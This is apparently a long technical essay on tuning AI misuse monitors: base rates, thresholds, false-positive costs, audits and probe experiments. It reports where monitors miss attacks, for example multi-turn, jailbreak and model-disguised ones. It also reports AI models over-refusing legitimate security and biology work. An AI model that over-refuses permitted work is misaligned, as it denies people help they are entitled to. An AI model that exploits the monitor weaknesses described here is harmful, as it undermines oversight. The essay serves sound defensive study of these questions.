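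Anthropic published neither a base rate nor a cost ratio, so outsiders can't check whether blocking so much minimized the expected harm from errors. Anthropic later rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related blocks by about 85% in its own tests. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design remain blocked, and Anthropic plans to rely on vetted access for those.

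### Three ways to set a threshold

Many operators set a threshold without estimating costs, for example by fixing the false positive rate or the precision. The table compares both methods with the least-cost rule, using a monitor whose scores follow bell curves and which matches the example monitor at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Each cell gives the detection rate, then the precision.

| Rule | Vetted platform | General chat service | Anonymous service |
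|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate fixed at 0.1% | 90%, 0.9% | 90%, 8.3% | 90%, 90% |
| Precision fixed at 50% | 48%, 50% | 72%, 50% | 98%, 50% |
| Least cost, miss 10 times as costly | 53%, 38% | 73%, 47% | 95%, 74% |
| Least cost, miss 10,000 times as costly | 95%, 0.3% | 99%, 0.7% | 99.9%, 7% |

If an operator fixes the false positive rate, a change in the base rate changes precision but not the threshold or the share of benign requests that the monitor interrupts. The operator needs only benign traffic to set this threshold, so the method is reasonable when nobody knows the base rate or when the operator has promised legitimate users a limit on interruptions.

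It takes a lot of data to show that a monitor's false positive rate is below a low ceiling. *BioFirewall* (2026), a screening system for AI agents that plan genome engineering, refused none of 288 legitimate research plans. The 95% upper bound on its false refusal rate is therefore 1.03%, which misses a 1% ceiling but is within the system's 3% tolerance. This bound assumes that the plans were independent, although they came from fixed templates. With no errors in n independent tests, the upper bound is roughly 3/n, so showing a rate below 0.05% would take about 6,000 benign requests with no false flags.

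If the operator fixes the precision (the share of flags that are correct), the threshold has to rise as harmful requests become rarer. This suits drastic actions, such as closing an account, because the operator can limit the share of innocent people among those affected. But the monitor then misses a larger share of harmful requests where they are rare. On the vetted platform it would miss about half of them, which is hard to defend if one of those requests could lead to mass casualties.

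The least-cost rule keeps the trade-off between the two errors constant. A request exactly at the threshold has the same probability of harm on every platform, while the detection rate, the false positive rate and precision all change. The rule is the best of the three if the operator can estimate both the base rate and the cost ratio, but these estimates are often what *Fundamental Laws of Binary Classification* (2022) calls "educated guesses". On the general chat service, with a miss 10 times as costly as a false positive, the rule gives a detection rate of 73%. If the estimated cost ratio is wrong by a factor of ten, the detection rate could be as low as 53% or as high as 87%, and an error of the same size in the base rate has the same effect.

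The simpler rules still imply a guess about the costs of error. *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) calculates an "equivalent" misclassification cost for a threshold chosen without any stated costs, and the same calculation works for the fixed false positive rate. At the 0.1% threshold, the bell-curve monitor's likelihood ratio is about 52, so this threshold minimizes expected cost only if a miss is about 1,900 times as bad as a false positive on the vetted platform, 190 times as bad on the general chat service and twice as bad on the anonymous service. An operator who uses one false positive rate everywhere is therefore treating a miss, relative to a false positive, as about 1,000 times more serious on the vetted platform than on the anonymous one. That could be right if the vetted platform offers a far more capable model, but few operators would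 choose it deliberately.

Developers also make this choice when they minimise a weighted sum of errors. Kramár and colleagues, for example, gave the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic.

### What a false positive costs

The most direct harm from false alarms is that the system refuses legitimate work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2024 on 2,390 prompts from a competition in which American students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every prompt had a legitimate purpose, but the models refused or gave only vague help on 12.2% of them. They refused 43.8% of requests about making systems more secure and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none about reading logs. Because the models are older and the figures cover only their own refusals, the results are a poor guide to how often a current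 monitor would fire, but they are better evidence of which kinds of legitimate work are most affected.

Safeguards can block legitimate requests when they are urgent. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own computers, and used it to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said in Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) that defenders can't have tools "refusing to examine malicious payloads" during an incident. Hugging Face didn't say how much time it lost to the blocked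 requests, and it finished the analysis in hours, when such work would usually take days. A company without the hardware or staff to run its own model would have lost more time.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) notes that in biology a language model now often coordinates several design tools, and a refusal at any step ends the run. If each of ten steps had an independent 5% chance of refusal, about 40% of runs would fail. The 19 models tested refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of the same 141 protein-design prompts. Some of these refusals may have been justified, since a third of the prompts concerned toxins or closely regulated pathogens. But the range is so wide that developers must be using very different cost ratios, explicitly or implicitly. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), which also found many refusals of routine biology tasks, concludes that developers don't agree on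 how much research value to give up for safety.

An operator can reduce the harm of a false alarm by responding with something milder than a refusal. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to a less capable model, so the user still gets an answer. If this harms a legitimate user a tenth as much as a refusal would, the required likelihood ratio falls to a tenth of its value, and the operator can justify a lower threshold that catches more of the harmful requests.

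Flags also take up reviewers' time. Security teams often measure this burden in false positives per day. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a study of intrusion alarms, uses the same measure. In one of its tests, a language model that reviewed the alarms cut false positives from 13.3 to 3.3 a day without dismissing a real attack. In several other set-ups, the review lowered the share of attacks detected from 53% to between 30% and 41%. Saving reviewers' time can therefore increase the number of missed attacks, which the operator has to weigh against the time saved.

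Extra computation is usually a smaller cost. Checking all traffic with a second, equally capable model could double the cost of running the service, according to Kramár and colleagues. If the second model checks only the 0.05% of exchanges that a probe flags, and each check costs as much as the original answer, the cost of running the service rises by 0.05%.

Wrongful action against an account can harm a user far more than one refused request. From January to June 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans (Anthropic, 2026). It reversed about 11% of appealed bans, up from about 3% in the previous six months, when it reversed 1,700 bans after 52,000 appeals. These figures cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries, so they don't give the error rate of a harm monitor. The reversals also leave out mistaken bans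 that users never appealed.

Even a careful review may not settle whether a ban was a mistake. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* covers five cases in which working scientists evaded safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged that it couldn't be certain whether they meant harm.

Most of the harm from false positives falls on biologists and security professionals. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic said that the model's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. But *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, a company that tests models, found refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Both figures can be true if few sessions involve those subjects. In that case, a virologist may be unable to use the model for work at all, even though the average is low.

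The burden can also spread to other users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says that a new cybersecurity classifier flags more benign requests during routine coding and debugging.

An operator can account for this uneven burden by using a separate C_FP, and so a separate threshold, for each kind of work. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* notes that costs can vary between cases. The cost of a miss also varies, since helping with a nerve agent is worse than helping with a phishing email.

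### One day of ten million exchanges

Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor catches 90 of the harmful requests and has a false positive rate of 0.05%, so it also flags about 5,000 benign ones. Only 90 of its roughly 5,090 flags are correct, or about one in 57.

Whether these flags are worth acting on depends on how much worse a miss is than a false positive. If a miss is 10 times as bad, catching 90 harmful requests prevents as much harm as 900 false positives would cause, but acting on the flags produces 5,000 false positives. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad, the harm prevented is equivalent to 900,000 false positives. The harm prevented equals the harm from false positives when a miss is about 56 times as bad.

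If a human reviewer needed five minutes per flag, the day's flags would take 424 hours, or the full working day of 53 people. A company might well pay for that to stop 90 attempts at building a weapon, but probably not to stop 90 requests for insulting poems, even though the detection rate of 90% and the false positive rate of 0.05% are the same in both cases.

### From exchanges to accounts

A monitor scores individual exchanges, but the operator may act against the whole account. When OpenAI introduced automated monitoring for GPT-5.3-Codex, it checked for risk at the account level and rerouted suspicious traffic to a weaker model, though it said it planned to move to request-level checks in most cases. *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (2026), a post on a personal blog, collects complaints that one flag affected later, unrelated sessions on the same account. These complaints are weak evidence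 of how often this happens, but they illustrate how one false positive can lead to many.

False alarms also add up over time. If the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of benign exchanges and the errors are independent, an account with 200 benign exchanges has a probability of

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

of getting at least one false flag. An operator who suspended accounts after a single flag would suspend nearly a fifth of the innocent users who had been this active.

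A flag is much weaker evidence that an account is malicious than that an exchange is harmful. Suppose a malicious account sends one harmful request among 200 exchanges, and the monitor catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. The malicious account has a 92% chance of getting at least one flag, compared with 18% for an innocent account with the same number of exchanges. The likelihood ratio is about 5 for the account, compared with 900 for the flagged exchange.

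To combine several flags, the operator has to count the unflagged exchanges as well. Let f₀ be the flag rate of innocent accounts and f₁ that of malicious ones. If all flags are independent once the type of account is known, k flags among n exchanges have a likelihood ratio of

(f₁ / f₀)ᵏ × ((1 − f₁) / (1 − f₀))ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

Suppose that 2% of a malicious account's requests are harmful. The monitor then flags about 1.9% of its exchanges, or nearly four in 200 on average. Just one flag in 200 exchanges has a likelihood ratio of 0.5, which halves the odds that the account is malicious, because a malicious account would probably have more. Three flags have a ratio of about 190. Ignoring the unflagged exchanges and multiplying three ratios of 900, one for each flag, would give 729 million.

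Even the more careful calculation can be badly wrong, because false flags on one person's similar questions tend to occur together. Campbell and colleagues found evidence of such clustering in a set of prompts that were all legitimate. For each prompt, they looked at the ten most similar prompts. The models had refused 32.7% of those similar to a refused prompt, compared with 12.3% of those similar to an answered one. The study did not follow individual accounts, where the clustering could be stronger because people often return to one subject.

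The effect on the evidence can be large. Suppose that 2.5% of innocent accounts belong to security professionals, and that the monitor flags 2% of their benign exchanges and 0.05% of those from other innocent accounts. The average false positive rate is still about 0.1%. The next table gives the probability that an account is malicious after 200 exchanges, assuming that one account in 1,000 is malicious.

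| Number of flags | If all innocent accounts have the same flag rate | If 2.5% belong to security professionals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 0.09% |
| 3 | 16% | 3.9% |
| 6 | 99.9% | 3.5% |

About 96% of accounts with six flags would be innocent, because security professionals are about as likely as malicious users to get six flags and there are 25 times as many of them. An operator who treated the flags as independent would wrongly be almost certain that such an account was malicious. Further flags can't separate security professionals from malicious users, so the operator needs other evidence, such as who owns the computers being tested.

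The general solution is to judge each new score in the light of the earlier ones. In place of its overall likelihood ratio, the operator uses

P(sᵢ | malicious, s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁) / P(sᵢ | innocent, s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁),

where sᵢ is the newest score, and multiplies these ratios together. In the example, the monitor flags an average innocent account's next exchange 0.1% of the time, but if it has just flagged that account once, the figure is 1%. The second flag is therefore much weaker evidence than the first.

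Estimating these probabilities requires reviewed accounts with known outcomes. An operator without such accounts can at least group near-identical requests and count each group once. If someone sends the same flagged request ten times in new conversations, the last nine flags add no evidence beyond the first, though persisting may itself be suspicious.

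## Measurement: estimating how common harmful requests are

The corrected score and the least-cost threshold both depend on the base rate, which an operator has to estimate from unlabelled traffic. Published figures are a starting point, but most of them count the messages that a classifier flagged or the accounts that a company banned, and neither count is the share of requests that are harmful.

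### Flag rates in public chat collections

Researchers have released several large collections of real conversations with chatbots. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains chats from people who agreed to be recorded in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations from a website where visitors try out and compare models. Neither service required an account. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains about 143,000 conversations that users of five commercial chatbots shared through public links.

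All three teams used OpenAI's moderation tool, a classifier for harmful text. Two also used Detoxify, an open-source classifier for toxic language.

| Collection | Unit | Flagged by OpenAI's tool | Flagged by Detoxify |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | User messages | 6.1% | 8.1% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Conversations | 5.4% | |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M, sample of 1,000 | User messages | 3.1% | |
| ShareChat: ChatGPT | User messages | 2.8% | 4.1% |
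| ShareChat: Perplexity | User messages | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| ShareChat: Grok | User messages | 4.0% | 5.2% |
| ShareChat: Gemini | User messages | 3.8% | 4.3% |
| ShareChat: Claude | User messages | 2.7% | 5.6% |

The two figures for LMSYS-Chat-1M differ partly because the higher one includes any conversation with at least one flagged message, whether from the user or the model. Zhao and colleagues calculated the lower figure from user messages only, to compare the dataset with their own.

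The classifiers often disagree. At least one flagged 10.5% of user messages in WildChat, but both flagged only 3.7%. Zhao and colleagues checked messages that only one classifier had flagged and found that most were toxic, so each classifier misses many toxic messages that the other catches. In ShareChat, Claude's users have the highest rate of the five platforms according to Detoxify and the second lowest according to OpenAI's tool, though the dataset has only 946 conversations with Claude.

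These classifiers also detect different kinds of misuse from those that most harm monitors target. About 89% of the user messages that OpenAI's tool flagged in WildChat were sexual. For LMSYS-Chat-1M, Zheng and colleagues report five categories: sexual content, harassment, violence, hate and self-harm. A polite request for working malware fits none of these categories, so the operator of a cybersecurity monitor can infer almost nothing about its base rate from a flag rate of 5%.

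The people in these collections aren't typical users either. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the LMSYS chats as evaluation sessions, in which people probe the models and tend to begin with adversarial or explicit prompts. ShareChat, by contrast, probably underrepresents harmful requests, because few people would publish a chat that could incriminate them.

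The rate can vary by model even on one website. On the LMSYS site, 2.3% of conversations with GPT-3.5-Turbo contained a flagged user message, compared with 23% of those with Vicuna-33B, an open model without comparable safety training. Some users may have chosen Vicuna because it refused less. The count also includes repeated prompts, so a few persistent people could account for much of the difference.

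### What companies publish

AI companies can see far more traffic than these researchers can, but the companies' reports mostly count enforcement actions. Anthropic's transparency report for the second half of 2024 lists 1.1 million banned accounts, and its next report lists 690,000. The reported number then rose to 1.45 million in late 2025 and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026.

The number of users may have grown over these six months, detection may have improved, or Anthropic may have enforced other rules more strictly, so this rise doesn't show that misuse became eight times as common. In the earlier reports, Anthropic gives only the usage policy as grounds for a ban, while in the later ones it adds other rules. It doesn't give the total number of accounts beside these counts, so outsiders can't convert them into a share of accounts, let alone of requests.

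According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), classifiers built from Claude models make the first decision about violations, alongside a separate system that compares uploaded images with databases of known child abuse material. The report covers only the parts of Claude.ai that fall under the EU law.

Threat reports describe misuse in much more detail but are no better as a source of base rates, because their authors select the cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and warns that these "aren't typical misuse". OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) has ten case studies, which don't show how many malicious users the service had.

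### Correcting a flag rate for errors

If an operator knows how often a monitor makes each kind of error, a flag rate can be converted into a base rate. Flags come from harmful requests that the monitor catches and from benign ones that it flags by mistake. With π for the base rate,

flag rate = detection rate × π + false positive rate × (1 − π).

Solving for π gives

π = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate).

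The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this estimate in 1978 for screening tests. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) reviews how it behaves. It works well when the condition is common, but when harm is rare, most flags are false, so the numerator is the difference between two nearly equal numbers.

If a monitor flags 0.05% of all traffic and catches 90% of harmful requests, the estimated base rate depends almost entirely on the monitor's false positive rate.

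| False positive rate | Implied base rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.056%, or 1 in 1,800 |
| 0.02% | 0.033%, or 1 in 3,000 |
| 0.04% | 0.011%, or 1 in 9,000 |
| 0.049% | 0.0011%, or 1 in 90,000 |
| 0.06% | −0.011%, which is impossible |

Raising the false positive rate from 0.04% to 0.049% cuts the estimate to a tenth of its value. The detection rate matters much less, since the estimate only doubles if the monitor catches 45% of harmful requests instead of 90%. A negative estimate means that at least one of the rates is wrong for this traffic or that the sample is too small.

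Measuring a monitor's false positive rate accurately enough to estimate the base rate of harmful requests would take a very large test. If a monitor wrongly flagged 76 of 190,000 benign requests, its estimated false positive rate would be 0.04%, with a 95% interval from 0.031% to 0.049%. The implied base rate could still be anywhere from 1 in 90,000 to 1 in 4,700.

Someone would also have to check that those 190,000 requests were benign. If the operator took them from live traffic with a base rate of 1 in 9,000, about 21 would be harmful and the monitor would flag 19 of these. Counting those 19 as false positives would raise the measured false positive rate from 0.04% to 0.05%. That equals the flag rate, so the estimated base rate would be zero. An operator who assumes that unreviewed traffic is benign will always get this result.

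In a medical example from Edwards and colleagues, a rapid HIV test was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%. Correcting for the test's errors lowered the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of this uncertainty arose because the validation study that measured those errors included only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive. An interval of two standard errors on either side would run from below zero to nearly 10%. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* warns that Rogan and Gladen's own interval, which relies on a similar approximation, performs poorly.

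Borrowing error rates from another platform saves effort but can make the corrected estimate wrong. The same shortcut is tempting when language models grade other models' answers, a setting in which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the Rogan–Gladen correction. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used one set of grading error rates to compare two models on biology questions. The grader's real error rates differed between the models, and the corrected result ranked the worse model above the better one with high confidence.

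The same reversal can happen with harm monitors. The example monitor's false positive rate was about 0.55% on the vetted platform for security teams, compared with 0.1% on the general chat service. An operator who used 0.1% for both would estimate that 1 in 200 requests on the vetted platform were harmful. Harmful requests would then appear 50 times as common there as on the general service, when they are actually a tenth as common.

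### Estimating the rate from unlabelled traffic

Two machine learning methods estimate the base rate on a new platform without labels from that platform. Both assume label shift, meaning that only the share of harmful requests differs between the training data and the platform.

Saerens and colleagues' expectation-maximisation method starts with a guess, such as the 50% share in a balanced training set. The operator uses the guess to convert every score into a probability of harm, and the average of these probabilities becomes the next guess:

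new π = (1/n) × Σ P(H | sᵢ, old π),

where sᵢ is the score of request i and n is the number of requests. The operator repeats this until the estimate stops changing. On the general chat service, using only the example monitor's flags, the estimate falls from 50% to 9.2%, 1.1%, 0.2% and 0.09%, and eventually settles near the true value of 0.01%.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, estimate class shares from a confusion matrix, a table of how often a classifier predicts each class for inputs of each true class. The operator measures the matrix on labelled data, counts the predictions on new traffic, and solves for the class shares that would produce those counts. The classifier's scores needn't be calibrated, but the matrix must be invertible. With two classes, it is invertible if the detection rate and the false positive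 rate differ, and the solution is the Rogan–Gladen estimate. With more classes, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and benign requests, the method estimates all the shares at once.

Both methods become less reliable when harm is rare because they count any unexpected excess of high scores as harmful traffic. If the false positive rate is 0.11% on the general chat service but was estimated at 0.1% from labelled data, the confusion-matrix estimate roughly doubles, from 0.01% to 0.021%. The expectation-maximisation method gives the same answer if it uses only flags. Using full scores can help, since harmful requests make up a larger share of the highest scores. But the estimate then depends on how often benign requests score that high, and a labelled set may contain only a handful that do.

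More traffic reduces random error but doesn't correct this bias. If the operator knew both error rates exactly, about 3.4 million requests from the general chat service would reduce the standard error to a fifth of the base rate. A large service may receive that many in a day, but if the operator underestimated the false positive rate by a tenth, the estimated base rate would still be twice the true one.

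### Score-stratified audits

An operator can avoid most of these assumptions by having people review a sample of the platform's own traffic. But a simple random sample would have to be very large. Liu (2019), in *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, explains that YouTube needs roughly 100 violating videos in a sample to estimate their share to within 20%. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, finding 100 harmful requests would take about a million reviews.

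A score-stratified audit needs far fewer. The operator divides the traffic into strata by score, reviews a large share of the high-scoring requests and a small share of the rest, and then weights each stratum by its share of traffic:

π = Σ Wₛ × hₛ / nₛ,

where Wₛ is the share of all requests that fall in stratum s, nₛ is the number reviewed there and hₛ is the number found harmful. The weights undo the uneven sampling, so a bad monitor makes the audit less precise but doesn't bias it. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, tested a closely related design for Pinterest in a simulation. When they made the scores much less informative, the average estimate moved by less than 0.3%, while the uncertainty grew by 63%.

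Liu shows that the best sampling rate for a stratum is proportional to the square root of its harmful share. On the general chat service, the example monitor flags 1,090 of every million requests. Of these, 90 are harmful, and the monitor misses another 10 harmful requests. The harmful share is about 8,000 times as high among flagged requests as among the rest, so the operator should sample flagged requests at about 90 times the rate. An operator with time for 11,000 reviews would check nearly all the flagged requests and about 10,000 of the others.

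The flagged part of this audit gives a reliable count of about 90 harmful requests per million, but the unflagged part is much less certain. Nine times out of ten, reviewers would find nothing harmful in the 10,000 unflagged requests they check, and the estimate would be 90 per million, slightly below the true 100. In most of the remaining cases they would find one harmful request, which would represent about 100 in the unflagged traffic and raise the estimate to 190.

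If the reviewers find nothing, the 95% upper bound is still 300 missed requests per million. Lowering it to 10 per million would take about 300,000 reviews. The audit therefore gives a good estimate of the monitor's precision but a poor one of its detection rate.

Sampling too heavily from high-scoring items makes the estimate less certain, because the few low-scoring items in the sample then carry huge weights. In the Pinterest simulation, sampling in proportion to the score narrowed the uncertainty by about 46% compared with sampling without regard to it. Sampling in proportion to the score's fourth power made the uncertainty nearly three times as wide as sampling in proportion to the score itself. Liu recommends drawing between 10% and 50% of the sample without regard to the score, which also helps if violators learn to keep their scores low.

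On Pinterest, the method found 6 to 11 times as many violations for the same number of reviews, though the company keeps its rates for sensitive policies confidential. Dobi and colleagues use a language model as the reviewer, which cuts the cost per label by about 95% but introduces new errors. If 0.1% of content violates a policy and the reviewer wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the items it flags are not violations. Pinterest applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when the reviewer's false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured share of violating content.

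Reviewer errors distort the estimate most when they occur among low-scoring requests. If the reviewer in the example audit wrongly labelled 0.1% of the 10,000 unflagged requests as harmful, those ten mistakes would add 1,000 harmful requests per million to the estimate, ten times the true rate. A person could prevent this with little work by rechecking every request labelled harmful in that stratum, since there would be only about ten. Pinterest already sends the items with the most influence on a suspicious estimate to experts.

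### Hidden intent, missed misuse and a moving rate

Even a careful audit counts only the malicious requests that reviewers recognise. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an influence operation whose accounts asked ChatGPT to extract usernames, remove hyperlinks and format data for worksheets. A reviewer who saw any one of these requests would call it harmless, so an audit of any size would leave them out of the base rate of malicious intent. The October edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes investigations that look for patterns in an actor's behaviour instead of isolated exchanges.

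A company may not see the whole pattern either. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that attackers may use different companies' models at different stages of an operation. Account records can also mislead. Anthropic describes a case in which criminals stole a company's AI access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so a count by account would attribute that traffic to a legitimate customer.

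Labels from past enforcement also miss any misuse that nobody caught. From January to June 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the American clearing house for child abuse material. It found 12,614 of these cases by matching images against known ones, and 2,018 with a classifier for new material. The first number may be larger partly because known images are easier to find. An operator who estimates a detection rate from such labels tests the monitor only on misuse that an earlier system could detect, so the estimate will probably be too high. The Rogan–Gladen formula will then give too low a base rate.

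The base rate also changes over time, and a few people can change it. In WildChat, 211 users accounted for 3,903 uses of one prompt designed to make the model write sexual content. If the monitor scores replies, the base rate also depends on the model. The share of toxic replies in WildChat fell sharply after June 2023, which Zhao and colleagues attribute mainly to an update to OpenAI's model.

Apparent changes in prevalence may come from the measurement itself. Dobi and colleagues report that day-to-day movements in Pinterest's estimates often come less from sampling error than from ambiguous policies, inconsistent labels and shifts in topic. When an estimate jumps, they label the same items again before accepting the change as real.

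For very rare harms, the base rate may change before anyone can measure it. The vetted platform has 10 harmful requests per million, so even a perfect reviewer would need to read 10 million requests to find the 100 harmful ones that Liu recommends. At a million requests a month, that would take ten months, and the result would be an average over a period in which the users, the model and the attackers' methods had probably all changed.

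## Controlled experiments: one probe, different traffic and different error weights

An operator could measure a probe's error rates once and reuse them if the base rate were the only difference between platforms. Several 2026 experiments test whether those rates carry over. Some kept the monitor fixed and changed the requests, while others kept the requests fixed and changed how much each kind of error counted.

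None of these experiments varied the base rate, but they can still separate its effects from others, because changing only the base rate changes neither the false positive rate nor the detection rate. If a monitor with a fixed threshold flags 1% of one benign set and 7% of another, the sets contain different kinds of requests, unless they are so small that the difference could be due to chance.

### The cost ratio behind a set of error weights

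Kramár and colleagues trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, and deliberately tested them on traffic unlike the training traffic. The ordinary benign prompts for training came from one Google product that uses Gemini, and those for validation and testing came from another. The researchers set thresholds on validation prompts unrelated to coding, then measured false positives only on coding prompts.

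They chose each threshold by minimising a weighted sum of error rates. False positives on ordinary prompts had a weight of 50, misses had a weight of 5, and false positives on hard negatives (benign security questions that resemble attacks) had a weight of 2. The validation set contained no hard negatives, so their weight didn't affect the threshold, which minimised

50 × false positive rate + 5 × miss rate.

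It is easy to read these weights as a judgement that a false positive is ten times as bad as a miss. But the weights apply to rates, and one percentage point of false positives covers far more requests than one percentage point of misses if attacks are rare. On a platform with base rate π, the expected cost per request is

(1 − π) · C_FP × false positive rate + π · C_FN × miss rate.

The two sums favour the same threshold if

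C_FN / C_FP = (5 / 50) × (1 − π) / π.

The table gives this ratio for the three example platforms. The second row uses a lower weight on misses, which Kramár and colleagues also tried.

| How many false positives one miss is worth | Vetted platform (1 in 100,000) | General chat service (1 in 10,000) | Anonymous service (1 in 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of 5 on misses | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
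| Weight of 1 on misses | 2,000 | 200 | 2 |

On the general chat service, these weights make a miss count 1,000 times as much as a false positive, even though they appear to penalize false positives heavily. The two errors would count equally only on a platform where one request in 11 was an attack.

With weights of 50 and 5, the best threshold on any platform flags every request whose score is at least ten times as probable among attacks as among ordinary prompts. If a developer ships this threshold to many customers, the implied cost ratio differs from customer to customer, as it does with a fixed false positive rate.

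### Two weightings of the same probe design

Kramár and colleagues first gave misses a weight of 1, found that the probes missed too many attacks, and raised the weight to 5. They published results for both weights. The design they selected for further tests performed as follows.

| | Weight of 5 on misses | Weight of 1 on misses |
|---|---|---|
| **False positives** | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.21% |
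| Ordinary long prompts | 1.23% | 0.37% |
| Benign security questions | 6.71% | 2.01% |
| Benign security conversations of several turns | 11.48% | 1.64% |
| **Misses** | | |
| Short attacks | 8.58% | 16.71% |
| Attacks inside long prompts | 3.03% | 9.96% |
| Attacks spread over several turns | 26.25% | 39.38% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.41% | 7.67% |
| Attacks disguised by a language model | 42.46% | 69.61% |

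The table compares two separately tuned monitors rather than one monitor at two thresholds. The researchers trained 100 copies of each probe from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest weighted error on the validation set, so changing the error weights could change which copy they kept as well as the threshold.

Moving from the first column to the second lowers the false positive rate on ordinary prompts by 0.49 percentage points and raises the miss rate on short attacks by 8.13 points. Per million requests on the general chat service, that means about 4,900 fewer false positives and eight more missed attacks, or about 600 false positives avoided for each extra miss. The ratio is six on the anonymous service and about 6,000 on the vetted platform.

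Suppose two operators are choosing between the same two monitors, and both consider a miss 100 times as bad as a false positive. The operator of the general chat service should choose the second monitor, because it avoids 600 false positives for each extra miss. The operator of the anonymous service should choose the first, because the base rate of malicious use is higher there and the second monitor avoids only six false positives for each extra miss.

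Both monitors have poor precision on the general chat service. If all benign traffic were like the ordinary prompts and all attacks were like the short ones, about 1.3% of the first monitor's flags and 3.8% of the second's would be correct.

The weights can also change which type of monitor looks best. Kramár and colleagues compared their probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to classify the same requests. With the higher weight on misses, the language model had a lower weighted test error than the selected probe, 2.04% against 2.64%. With the lower weight, the probe did better, 0.88% against 1.32%. Many of the paper's comparisons have wide, overlapping error bars, so these gaps don't establish a firm ranking. They do show that any claim that one monitor beats another depends on the chosen weights, and therefore on the base rate those weights imply.

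The study covers one kind of misuse and scores only the user's prompts. Its attacks came from security experts or automated generation, not live traffic, so its miss rates may not match those for real attackers.

### Benign requests that resemble attacks

The base rate can't explain why the selected probe flags benign security questions nearly ten times as often as ordinary short prompts.

If a share q of a platform's benign traffic is security work, the overall false positive rate is

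(1 − q) × 0.7% + q × 6.71%.

If a tenth of benign traffic is security work, the false positive rate is about 1.3%, nearly double the 0.7% for ordinary prompts. If half is, the rate is 3.7%. At the general chat service's base rate, about one flag in 78 is correct with no security work, one in 143 with a tenth, and one in 406 with half. An operator who knew the exact base rate but still assumed a 0.7% false positive rate would expect one in 78 in all three cases.

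The 6.71% is uncertain. Almost all the percentages that Kramár and colleagues report for these questions are multiples of 1/149, which suggests the test set had 149 such questions and the probe flagged ten. A 95% interval would then run from about 4% to 12%. Even the lower end is several times the rate for ordinary prompts.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, which classified text rather than activations, flagged 0.3% of ordinary prompts and 14.09% of the security questions, a much wider gap than the probe's. This suggests that reading activations isn't the cause of the problem, or at least not the only one.

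Harmful and legitimate requests resemble each other even more closely in Schwarz's 70 matched pairs. His probes detected 94% to 100% of the harmful requests, but they also flagged 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones. On XSTest, the standard set of 250 harmless prompts, they flagged at most 1.2%. A developer who tested only on XSTest would have concluded that the probes almost never flag legitimate requests.

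This outcome was possible because he chose the thresholds only to catch about 95% of openly harmful requests, with no limit on the false positive rate. The rule happened to work on XSTest because its prompts score far below openly harmful requests, whereas legitimate requests on dangerous topics score almost as high as harmful ones.

Resetting the threshold doesn't solve the problem. Schwarz set a new threshold for each probe using some of the matched pairs and tested it on the rest. The average of the miss rate and the false positive rate was still between 23% and 33%, compared with 50% for guessing. The probes ranked the harmful request above its own partner in 83% to 93% of pairs. But some legitimate requests on dangerous topics scored higher than harmful requests on milder ones, so no single threshold could separate the two groups.

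Other ways of building the probe gave different errors on the same 70 pairs.

| Probe, with a threshold set before the test | Harmful requests detected | Legitimate requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original probes | 94–100% | 69–99% |
| Three other types of classifier, same training data | 20–67% | 0–21% |
| Two probes that allow for correlations between activation entries, broader training data | 87–97% | 13–26% |

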